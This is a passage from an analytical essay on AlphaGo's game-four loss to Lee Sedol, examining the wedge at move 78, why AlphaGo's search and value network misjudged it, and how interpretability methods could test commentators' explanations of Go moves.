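The tester then put L11 on the board and had Leela Zero play Black against Lee's actual moves. With up to a million playouts per move, Leela Zero chose the same replies as AlphaGo until move 83, so it also played K10 and missed L10. A 4-dan amateur who read the results confirmed this. He was disappointed because he thought a strong amateur could find L10 given time to think, and he recalled that other programs had refuted the wedge correctly.

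AlphaGo had played N8 at move 83. Leela Zero searched that move but ranked L15 first for most of its search, then switched to L14 after about 1.7 million playouts. From there the tester had Leela Zero play both sides, at two million playouts per move. Black won by resignation when White's win rate fell below 10%.

This result is more surprising than the missed refutation because it suggests that K10 alone did not lose the game. Black had answered the wedge with the inferior move and still won. But this was one game, with the same network playing both sides. If the network evaluated the fight in the centre incorrectly, it could have missed White's best continuation, as it had missed L10. Lee may well have played White's side of that fight better than Leela Zero did. A more convincing test would compare the results of many games played by a stronger program from the positions after K10 and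 after L10.

KataGo, which was much stronger, provides better evidence on the main question. AI Sensei's January 2020 review, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)*, reports that KataGo would have answered move 78 calmly and kept a comfortable lead. The review does not give the network version, the number of playouts or the moves KataGo would have played, so it cannot confirm An's line in detail. Its conclusion still agrees with those of Kim, Zhang and Redmond, and a comfortable lead for Black is worse for White than the close endgame predicted on Kirby's website.

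### Was it a brilliant move?

By the standard of soundness, a brilliant move must achieve its purpose against the best reply, and move 78 does not. Several professionals found the reply L10, An's analysis gives the moves that follow it, and a much stronger engine still evaluated Black as ahead.

But this standard is not very helpful to a player who is already losing. If Black was winning at move 77 with correct play, every white move would fail against correct play, so Lee could not use soundness to choose among them. He could have chosen the line that lost by the fewest points, but a narrow loss counts the same as a heavy one, so he had good reason to look for the move most likely to lead AlphaGo into a mistake.

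L11 looks very good by that practical standard. It required Black to find L10 and then G10 a few moves later. AlphaGo and Leela Zero both missed L10, and so did An, an 8-dan professional, while he was watching. Solomon first called L11 a bluff, then decided that this was disrespectful. He explained that a trick play in Go means passing up a better move in the hope of deceiving the opponent, whereas Lee had probably played the best move available, which was also the most complicated. In 2026 Lee said he had avoided the correct move on purpose, which would make L11 a trick play by Solomon's definition, but neither Lee nor the newspapers named the better move.

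The practical standard also has a weakness, because it makes the quality of a move depend on the opponent. Kim found L10 during a broadcast, so against him the same move might have lost quickly. Lee had only three lost games to learn from, which limited how much he could have understood about AlphaGo. IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* (2016) quotes Hassabis's post that Lee had "pressured" AlphaGo into its mistake, which sounds as if Lee knew where AlphaGo was weak. Nobody has published a test of how AlphaGo would have answered White's other options at move 78, so it is unclear whether L11 was especially difficult for it or whether several complicated moves would have worked as well.

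Solomon compared the wedge with move 125 of game three, played the day before. He thought Lee had also been losing then and hoping AlphaGo would make a mistake. AlphaGo did not make one, and move 125 did not become famous.

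## Why did AlphaGo answer move 78 badly and notice late?

AlphaGo answered Lee's wedge at L11 with K10 instead of L10, and its value network still rated Black well ahead for several more moves. DeepMind released a few figures from the game and its researchers suggested possible causes, but they have not publicly established the cause.

### From move 77 to the resignation

Hassabis posted on Twitter during the game. 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo [Video]* quotes his first message, in which he said that AlphaGo had thought it was doing well but "got confused on move 87". He then clarified that AlphaGo had made the mistake at move 79 and only realised it around move 87. In another post, he explained that by "thought" and "realisation" he just meant the output of the value network. NPR (2016) quotes his figures: "It was around 70% at move 79 and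 then dived on move 87."

| Move | Player | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 77 | AlphaGo | Redmond read the move as an attempt to simplify |
| 78 | Lee | The wedge at L11 |
| 79 | AlphaGo | K10, with the value output around 70% |
| 80–86 | Both | Lee's centre stones start to connect, and Hassabis mentions no fall in the value output |
| 87 | AlphaGo | The value output dives, and AlphaGo plays a threat that does not work |
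| 161 | AlphaGo | Another threat that does not work |
| 180 | Lee | AlphaGo resigns |

These figures show when the value output fell, but not that move 79, at K10, was the mistake. If the output stayed near 70% after that move, it gave DeepMind no sign that the move was wrong. Hassabis probably learned that from human analysis, perhaps from Kim's broadcast or from colleagues who had reviewed the position.

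The 70% estimate may have been about right if Hassabis meant the position before AlphaGo replied, when Black could still play L10. AI Sensei's KataGo review also puts Black comfortably ahead there. The defeat alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because a program with a 70% chance of winning should lose three such games in ten. Better evidence of an error is that AlphaGo's estimate apparently stayed high after K10, while AlphaGo played three more moves and Lee played four.

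Hassabis did not say how far the output dived. AlphaGo played on until move 180, and the version that beat Fan Hui resigned when its whole search gave every move less than a 10% chance of winning. If that rule still applied, the search gave at least one move a chance of 10% or better on each of AlphaGo's 47 turns from move 87 to move 179.

### A move the search had hardly examined

At the press conference, Redmond said he thought move 78 had surprised AlphaGo too. The policy network's estimate supports him. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37, and a member of apetresc's thread remembered Hassabis saying in an interview that it was lower. As with move 37, the figure is a prior, best read as an order of magnitude.

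The low prior mattered most before Lee played. Because AlphaGo also searched during his turns, it usually had a head start on its reply. *Thinking time charts for AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* (yoyoma, 2016) gives an example from game one, where Lee spent longer on move 52 than on any other move. The move was expected, and AlphaGo answered it very quickly.

AlphaGo had almost no head start on its reply to move 78, at L11, because it had barely searched that move while Lee was thinking. Of a million simulations of Lee's options, run with the exploration constant from October 2015, L11 would have received about four if it had looked five percentage points worse than his best move, and only about a hundred even if it had looked just as good. As Lee kept thinking, AlphaGo mostly searched more positions that never arose.

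One member of apetresc's thread suspected that AlphaGo made the mistake because it had only the seconds after the wedge to read the position, which made its reading much weaker than normal. He had the impression that K10 came even faster than usual. Another member checked a chart of thinking times and found that AlphaGo had taken its usual time, about one minute. The exact number of seconds is uncertain because the figure was read from a fan's chart.

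In a minute, the search could run up to 2.4 million simulations at the 2015 rate on 40 threads. Once L11 was on the board, its prior no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could examine its own replies. L10 was an atari, which strong amateurs consider almost by reflex, so the policy network probably gave it a fairly high prior. If that prior was 10% and L10 looked five percentage points worse than K10, L10 would still have received about 5,000 of every million simulations. AlphaGo therefore almost certainly examined L10 and preferred K10.

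The time AlphaGo took is also weak evidence that K10 was a clear choice. In the version Silver and colleagues described, AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move and the move with the best average result were different. If DeepMind kept this rule, the usual minute AlphaGo spent on K10 suggests that the move was both. AlphaGo took longer over move 87, which would fit a search in which the leading move had suddenly started to look bad.

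A lack of preparation explains the delay even less well than it explains K10. By move 85, AlphaGo had searched the fight on four of its own turns and during Lee's turns in between, yet Hassabis dated the fall in the value output to move 87. If AlphaGo had only needed more time to search, the output should have started to fall earlier. The low prior explains why AlphaGo didn't expect the wedge, but not why it chose K10 or why the value output fell so late.

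### A wrong estimate of the position

Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, discussed the mistake at a computer games conference in the Netherlands on 29 June 2016. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) describes the lecture in general terms. *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread started by wineandgolover (2016), contains a fuller summary of the video. On one slide, Huang listed two possible causes, both with question marks. The answer may have been too deep in the search tree, which is called a horizon effect, or the value network may have been weak here because its training set had too few similar positions.

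A weak value network explains the late drop more simply, because the figures Hassabis gave came from that network. If it rated the positions after K10 too highly for Black, averaging those ratings in the search would not have exposed the move as a mistake. By move 87 the fight may have been settled enough for the network's ratings to reflect that White's stones were escaping.

The gap in the training data may have had the same cause as L11's low prior. In the self-play games that trained the value network, the search also started with the moves to which the policy network gave the highest probability. If the program rarely played wedges like L11, it rarely reached the positions that follow them, and the value network had few examples from which to learn who was winning there. This may explain both the low prior and the wrong estimate, although nobody at DeepMind has confirmed it.

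The 2015 training method included a safeguard against narrow data. In each self-play game, the program made one random legal move, and the position right after it became the training example. This added variety, but a random move in a tense fight is usually bad, so such a method produces many positions where an odd move has failed and very few where it starts a good combination. DeepMind had changed how it produced these games by March 2016, and it hasn't said whether it kept the random move.

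The rollouts may have misjudged the fight too. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation by rollouts is often inaccurate. White's centre stones needed a few exact moves to survive. If the rollouts' crude move predictor often missed one of them, the stones would have died in many of the simulated games, and Black would have looked safer than it was. Hassabis gave no rollout figures, so this is only a possibility.

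Comparing the value network's outputs for the positions right after K10 and right after L10 could help show how much the network contributed to the mistake. If it rated K10 higher from the start, it had the two moves in the wrong order. If it rated L10 higher, the search must have ranked L10 lower later, after examining the continuations. Neither Hassabis nor Huang gave these two numbers.

### Was the answer too deep?

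A program suffers from a horizon effect when the moves that decide a fight lie further ahead than it searches. The positions it reaches still look fine, so it does not change course until the decisive moves come within its search depth.

The value output fell eight moves after the mistake. AlphaGo could run millions of simulations, but how deep its search reaches depends on whether it gives the right moves a high probability. Suppose that two million simulations went through K10, and that 70% of the simulations that reached each of AlphaGo's next three turns followed the line from the game.

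| Share of simulations that follow each of Lee's four moves | Simulations left at move 87 |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 165,000 |
| 20% | about 1,100 |
| 5% | about 4 |

AlphaGo would have examined the position at move 87 in detail before playing K10 if it had expected Lee's replies, but hardly at all if it had rated each of them unlikely. Whether the position was "too deep" for the search therefore depended partly on the policy network, whose priors decided which lines the search explored first.

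The same problem could explain why AlphaGo rejected L10. In An's analysis, Black needs the quiet move G10 six moves later, and the more natural alternatives let White break out. If L10 received 5,000 simulations and 70% of them stayed on the main line at each step, about 800 would have reached the position where Black needs G10. The search could have tried G10 there, but the move's benefit appears only after several further accurate moves. If the first results were poor, the search would have rated L10 as failing. Gamesorry also thought L10 failed until he saw G10.

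This account explains both the choice of K10 and the late drop, but only if the value network also misjudged the positions where the search stopped. Either a perfect value network or a complete search would have found the danger after K10 on its own. Both of Huang's causes can therefore be right, and asking which one was to blame may amount to asking which would have been easier to fix.

In apetresc's thread, RobertJasiek argued that AlphaGo lost because it "does not read". To him, reading means checking every relevant reply down to a clear result, whereas Monte Carlo tree search only samples them and leaves gaps. Another member answered that humans do not read by that definition either. The definition is too strict, but the objection has some substance, because nothing in the published method except the check for ladders made AlphaGo verify a local fight before relying on its averages. A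 strong human player who sees an unexpected wedge will usually stop and try to read out each reply.

### The threats from move 87 onwards

K10 was a plausible reply in a difficult fight, and professionals needed analysis to show what was wrong with it. But some of AlphaGo's moves from 87 on immediately looked bad to ordinary club players. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf singles out moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute. Such threats lose points, or at least give up options that might have been useful later.

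Kierulf starts from AlphaGo's goal, which was to maximise its chance of winning, not its score. A human who is behind by a few points can keep the game close and wait for a mistake. For AlphaGo, a narrow loss counted the same as a heavy one, so once it was behind, it searched for anything that might still win.

He then argues that the tree search made empty threats look better than they were. In some simulations, the opponent ignores the threat and AlphaGo does very well. Averaging these with the rest raises the threat's estimated value, even though no strong player would ignore it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the size of the effect.

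| | AlphaGo behind | AlphaGo ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate without the threat | 20% | 70% |
| Win rate if the opponent answers correctly | 18% | 68% |
| Win rate if the opponent ignores the threat | 95% | 98% |
| Share of simulations ignoring it before the threat looks worthwhile | 2.6% | 6.7% |

A player who is behind has more to gain from an unanswered threat, so the threat becomes attractive even if the opponent mistakenly ignores it in fewer simulations. This fits Kierulf's observation that AlphaGo's play got worse only after its chances of winning had dropped.

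However, the effect should shrink as the search continues. The selection rule also steers simulations toward the opponent's best reply, so a smaller share of them ignore the threat. With the constant from 2015, and half of the prior on replies that ignore the threat, about 5% of simulations would ignore it after 1,000 visits to the threat, but only about 0.5% after 100,000. In the example above, the threat would stop seeming worthwhile after roughly 4,000 visits. AlphaGo had time for far more visits, so averaging alone probably doesn't explain move 87, unless the Seoul settings were very different.

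Kierulf also thinks the value network would have rated such an exchange as a loss but could not outweigh the rollouts. In the published method, AlphaGo averaged the value network's outputs over the same tree, so that average also included the positions where the opponent had ignored the threat.

A horizon effect can produce the same kind of move. A threat and its answer add two moves to the game, which can push the decisive loss beyond the part of the tree that the search examines well. The position after the exchange then looks slightly better, although nothing has improved. Such moves also carried little penalty under AlphaGo's goal, because giving up a point or two hardly changes the win rate in a game that is already nearly lost. Without the search figures for move 87, nobody outside DeepMind can tell how much each of these effects contributed.

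Kierulf proposed two remedies. His own program, SmartGo, adjusts komi internally when it is behind, so that it plays more sensible moves, as if the game were still close. He doubted that this would work for AlphaGo, whose value network did not estimate the margin. Silver and colleagues had trained that network specifically for a komi of 7.5 points, which supports his doubt. His other suggestion was to judge a threat by the opponent's best reply instead of an average over replies. This would keep weak replies from inflating the estimate, but it would not have helped at move 79, where AlphaGo was apparently wrong about the best replies.

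### What DeepMind found

Hassabis told the press after the game that the team was "not sure what happened yet". He said they would go back to Britain, look at all the statistics and fix the problem (transcript in Lee and Park, 2017, *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'*). He also said that Lee's play had pressured AlphaGo into mistakes. One commenter in apetresc's thread saw this as public relations, because Hassabis had earlier said plainly that the mistake was at move 79. The suspicion is only partly fair, because Hassabis still called AlphaGo's errors mistakes and said that the team had come to Seoul to find its weaknesses.

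In a statement published by beSUCCESS, Silver described the problem as a hole in AlphaGo's knowledge. The program had improved by playing against itself, he said, "so it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". He congratulated Lee on finding a sequence in the centre that led AlphaGo into one, and added that internal tests alone rarely reveal such weaknesses. His description fits a program that learns mostly by playing opponents that share its habits. In the statement, he didn't specify whether the hole was in the policy network, the value network or both.

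In an interview after Lee had retired, Silver said that the team had found before the match that AlphaGo developed what they called a "delusion" in about one game in five, misunderstanding part of the position for tens of moves. Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for this reason. At that rate, the chance of at least one delusion in a five-game match is about two in three. DeepMind therefore knew before the match that a failure of this general kind was likely, although it couldn't predict which position would cause it.

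*Where does AlphaGo go now?* (Hurley, 2025) reports that Silver cancelled a sightseeing trip planned for the next day so that the team could look for bugs in the code, but they found none. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told Hurley that the "bug" was Lee's ingenious move. Lee later said that he had won because of a bug. If the team's search was thorough, he was right only in his loose sense of the word, because the code worked as intended and what AlphaGo had learned was inadequate for the position.

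The day after the game, Garlock wrote that top members of the team had reviewed it with Redmond but were still trying to understand the mistake. Redmond could help them establish that move 78 should have failed and which replies mattered, but he could not tell them why the networks had rated those replies as they did.

Silver recalled in the same interview that during game five the team became convinced AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion, because it kept predicting a win in a position they didn't trust. They realised only in the last few moves that the prediction had been right. A high win rate could mean either that AlphaGo was winning or that it was badly mistaken, and the team could not tell which from the win rate alone.

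By the end of June, Huang reported that the problem was fixed. According to wineandgolover's thread, the latest version of AlphaGo found the correct response when given the same position. The thread does not name the move, but if it was L10, the new version kept Black's advantage, according to the professionals' analysis. A member who had watched the lecture understood that the team had mostly just trained the program more.

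The repair doesn't show which of Huang's two causes was responsible, because more training can help the value network recognise the danger after K10 and also improve the policy network so that the search finds moves like G10 sooner. DeepMind could have tested the causes separately by putting only the new value network, or only the new policy network, into the Seoul program and rerunning the position. It could also have given the old program an hour instead of a minute. Huang mentions no such tests on his slide.

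DeepMind disclosed the approximate prior of move 78, the value output at move 79, the timing of the drop, and that a later version answered correctly. Hassabis, Silver and Huang did not give the visit counts for K10 and L10, the continuation AlphaGo expected after K10, or the rollout average. With that information, an outsider could tell whether AlphaGo had missed Lee's replies or had examined them and misjudged the result.

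Correcting one position is also little evidence that AlphaGo would play others correctly. An audience member at Leiden asked Huang how many more holes like the one in game four AlphaGo's network contained, and the forum summary lists the question without an answer. Much stronger programs still have some. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to exploit KataGo, and these beat it in more than 97% of games by luring it into serious blunders (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

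## Can a Go network's reasons be tested against commentators' words?

In popular explanations, AlphaGo played move 37 for influence in the centre and missed a cut at move 78. The figures DeepMind released can't test these explanations, because priors and win rates rank moves and positions but don't show which features of the board, such as central influence or a cut, led to those rankings. Researchers have since found ways to look for such features inside Go and chess networks, but they have not applied these methods to move 37 or move 78.

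### Program output and human reasons in DeepMind's commentaries

DeepMind's commentaries of September 2016 mix AlphaGo's data with human reasons, often in the same paragraph. In the game five commentary, Fan writes "AlphaGo thought" or "AlphaGo believes" when he reports moves and variations from the program. But he also writes that AlphaGo "felt very optimistic", which is his own interpretation of a solid move. The table sorts some of the statements by origin.

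| Statement about game five | Origin |
|---|---|
| Black should have extended at move 17 instead of attacking White's top group | AlphaGo's preferred variation |
| Lee's shoulder hit at move 69 went too deep | Some human commentators |
| AlphaGo would also have played move 69 | AlphaGo's preferred move |
| If White attaches in the corner too early, the result may be bad | Meng Tailing, citing professional research |
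| White's jump at move 100 means that AlphaGo was optimistic | Fan's inference |

The program's statements contain no reasons. AlphaGo's choice of move 69 contradicts the commentators who thought the move went too deep, but it doesn't show what they had overlooked.

AlphaGo's variations are more useful for checking what people expected to happen next. Fan shows an alternative to Lee's move 43 that AlphaGo preferred. Nearly every commentary had assumed that White would answer it with a double hane, bending around Black's stones twice in a row. In AlphaGo's variation, White extends instead. Fan adds that AlphaGo might still have switched to the double hane in a real game.

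In *Game 3*, Fan describes how he and the two 9-dan professionals worked out an explanation for a move in one of AlphaGo's games against itself. White's move 136 seemed to give away points. After several hours, they worked out that without it Black would have had a better capturing threat later. Then Zhou Ruiyang found a reply that let Black capture three stones, which seemed to undermine the explanation. Finally they saw that losing the three stones was acceptable for White. Anyone can check these variations on a board, but the human players found them, and AlphaGo may have preferred move 136 for some other reason. Fan writes of an earlier fight in the same game that "sadly we cannot see its internal variations".

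Gu Li and Zhou had also called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour at a point where AlphaGo gave White a win rate of 51.5%. Any reasons they gave for a large white advantage would have explained an advantage that AlphaGo's estimate did not show. Elsewhere, Fan marvels that in Go "no matter the move, there is some way to make it work". If he is right, professionals could have found good reasons for P7 as well, so their reasons for P10 are weak evidence of how AlphaGo chose it.

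A program that writes its own commentary might not help. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests whether language models understand Go terms, cites earlier work in which such models recommended good moves but explained them inaccurately and misused the terminology.

### Probing for the annotators' words

A neural network processes a board in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Researchers probe a layer by training a simple classifier to predict something from its activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

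Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used 458,182 comments on 9,524 full-size games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They chose the 30 most common Go terms, with 60 ordinary words as controls, and trained probes to predict from the board position whether the comment would contain each word.

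They probed two policy networks. One learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at 1 kyu, just below the amateur dan grades. The other was ELF OpenGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above one whose comment does not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

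| Word in the comment | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Moyo (sphere of influence) | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Reading | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| "Opponents" (control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one of the same design. So the networks contain some information related to what people call influence. But the control word "opponents" scored higher than "influence", probably because, as the researchers suggest, it tends to occur with certain Go terms. The probe for "influence" may also have relied on something else, such as the number of stones on the board. Annotators probably discuss influence mostly before the board fills up, so that number alone might predict the word better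 than chance.

The networks may have represented cuts despite the low score for "cut", because annotators often leave obvious things unmentioned. Tomlin and colleagues therefore also defined four patterns by rule, including cuts, and the probes for these averaged 0.96 and 0.98. Their rule counts a move as a cut if it stops the opponent from connecting two groups on the next turn and the new stone has at least two empty neighbouring points. Lee's wedge at L11 appears to qualify, because it blocked the direct connection between K11 and M11 and left L10 and L12 empty.

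To test the explanation of move 78, researchers would need a probe that distinguishes L11 from other cutting points. They would run it on the activations of AlphaGo's networks for the position after move 77. Finding that the activations didn't represent the cut would support the claim that AlphaGo missed it. If they did represent it, AlphaGo's error would have to be in how it evaluated the cut or the moves after it.

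For move 37, the same researchers could compare the "influence" score after P10 with the score after P7. A much higher score after P10 would fit the popular explanation, while equal scores would count against it. But even a large difference would only be a correlation, as Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge about probing in general. A network can contain information that it doesn't use for its output. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes a test called concept amplification. Researchers could apply a similar test to move 37 by strengthening the "influence" part of AlphaGo's activations and checking whether its evaluation of P10 rose.

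The choice of layer also matters. Tomlin and colleagues could predict annotators' words best from the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found the opposite in a chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers, which they credit with its strong play, reached only 50–65%. If AlphaGo's networks were like this one, a probe could find "influence" in an early layer even if the later layers determined the move on some other basis.

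### Taking stones off the board

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, worked with KataGo's value network and measured which stones it evaluated in combination. They removed stones from a position and recorded how the output changed. In the simplest case, with two stones A and B and the rest of the board fixed, the calculation is:

```
interaction = v(A and B) − v(A only) − v(B only) + v(neither)
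```

Here v is the logarithm of the odds of winning. Suppose that the black stone at R15 adds 0.3 to Black's v when P10 is on the board but only 0.2 when it isn't. The interaction is then 0.1, which means that the two stones are worth more together than separately. (These figures are invented.)

This method could separate two of the explanations of move 37. If P10 linked Black's corners, it should have positive interactions with R15 and Q5. If its main purpose was to restrain White's stone at Q11, it should lose most of its value when the researchers remove Q11. The method is less suitable for testing central influence, because influence concerns empty points and the method measures only stones. For move 78, the researchers could check whether L11 interacted with White's stones at K13 and N11 after AlphaGo's reply at K10. Interactions near zero would suggest that the value network had treated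 the wedge as an isolated stone.

The number of boards to evaluate doubles with every stone analysed, so Zhou and colleagues analysed only ten stones at a time, which takes 1,024 boards. Analysing all 37 stones on the board after move 37 would take about 137 billion. Removing stones also produces positions unlike those in real games, and the researchers had to correct a bias in KataGo's estimates when one colour had far more stones than the other. When they showed the results to professional players, many of the combinations fitted the players' understanding of Go and a few conflicted with it.

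### The first choice and the choice after search

Another way to narrow down a program's reasons is to compare the move its policy network ranks first with the move it plays after searching. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) made this comparison on endgame puzzles where an exact solver could determine every correct move. On 22 difficult puzzles from a textbook, a strong KataGo network found a correct move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with a search of 100 visits. For a much weaker network, search raised the figure only from 40% to 43.6%.

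As the number of visits doubled ten times, up to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, where K1 was the only winning move, the losing move F11 began with a low prior and ended up with nearly all the visits. From the outside, this looks like move 37, where the search also overruled a low prior. A search that promotes an unlikely move has therefore not necessarily found a good one.

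DeepMind could run the same comparison on the Seoul program. P10 was almost certainly not the policy network's first choice at move 37, so the test would count how many visits it took for P10 to become the program's choice. If a few hundred were enough, the value network was probably responding to something general about the position, as the explanation from central influence implies. If it took a million, P10 probably depended on particular variations, which a commentator would need to show.

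For move 78, the position to test is the one after Lee's wedge, with more visits each time.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The policy network prefers K10, and a longer search switches to L10 | AlphaGo had read too little |
| The policy network prefers L10, and the search switches to K10 | The evaluations misled the search |
| AlphaGo prefers K10 at every length of search | More reading of this amount could not correct the error |

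Testing the network at a single search length would not be enough, because in the puzzles the preferred move could change back and forth as the search got longer. Husna and Müller could tell exactly which moves were correct, but only because their puzzles consisted of small, separate areas. No solver can do this for the positions at move 37 or move 78, so researchers would have to rely on a stronger engine for the correct answer.

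### Ideas that players can learn

Probing can only find concepts that the researchers already have a word for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network without naming them first. It opens with move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had, but all its experiments are about chess.

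They started from two lines of play in AlphaZero's search tree, one that the search preferred and one that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line:

```
make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, such that
v · (activations in preferred line at step t)
    ≥ v · (activations in rejected line at step t)   for every t
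```

A small sum keeps the description simple. Most directions found this way were not useful, so the researchers tested whether the idea behind each one could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the idea. If its play improved in new positions of the same kind, the idea applied beyond a single position. They removed 97.6% of the candidates because they could find no earlier version that had learned little enough of the idea. They also removed ideas that they could describe at least as well from human games as from AlphaZero's own.

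Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the remaining ideas. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for eight ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. There was no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without studying the solutions in between. Schut and colleagues note that the players may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves, and call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right given the small number of players.

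Researchers studying move 37 would contrast the line AlphaGo predicted after P10 with the one it predicted after P7, then look for other positions that fit the same direction. The claim that AlphaGo had a new idea about the centre would have real support if most of these positions had stones pressing from the fifth line towards an open centre, and if professionals who studied them could predict AlphaGo's moves in new positions. If the direction fitted only the game-two position, P10 would look more like a good move for that particular position.

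The teaching part of the method is more useful for move 78, where the question is what AlphaGo lacked. The later version of AlphaGo that answered the wedge correctly could teach the Seoul version. If the Seoul version learned to play L10 after training on a small set of similar wedges that excluded the game-four position, it would have been missing a teachable idea. If it improved just as much after training on random positions, general weakness would be the better explanation.

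Even a successful study would not produce a sentence like "AlphaGo wanted influence". Schut and colleagues use their own words to describe the ideas they found, and warn that these descriptions may not fully capture the ideas.

### When KataGo agrees with AlphaGo

DeepMind has not released the Seoul networks, so outsiders would have to run these tests on other programs. KataGo is the obvious candidate because it is strong, open-source and widely studied. If KataGo chooses the same move as AlphaGo, that is evidence that the move is good, but AlphaGo could have chosen it for different reasons.

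KataGo learned Go without human games, and Husna and Müller mention that it also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point. KataGo might therefore have chosen P10 in AI Sensei's review because it predicted a higher score with that move. AlphaGo's value network never estimated the score.

Different networks may still have much in common. In Tomlin and colleagues' study, words that were easy to predict from one network were nearly always easy to predict from the other, with a correlation of 0.97, although one was trained to imitate human games and the other by reinforcement learning. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from a network trained without human games. If several independently trained Go networks all stopped favouring P10 when researchers removed Q11, it would be reasonable to guess that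 AlphaGo's network would have too. The correlation is weaker support for this guess than it looks, because it is based on averages over thousands of games and partly reflects how consistently annotators use each word.

For move 78, KataGo is a poor substitute for AlphaGo because it evaluates the wedge correctly. It can show that AlphaGo had a better reply, but it cannot reproduce AlphaGo's error. The small Leela Zero network from the 2018 test is more promising, since it also answered with K10. Researchers could examine that network's internals to find out why it preferred K10, although AlphaGo might have made the same mistake for a different reason.
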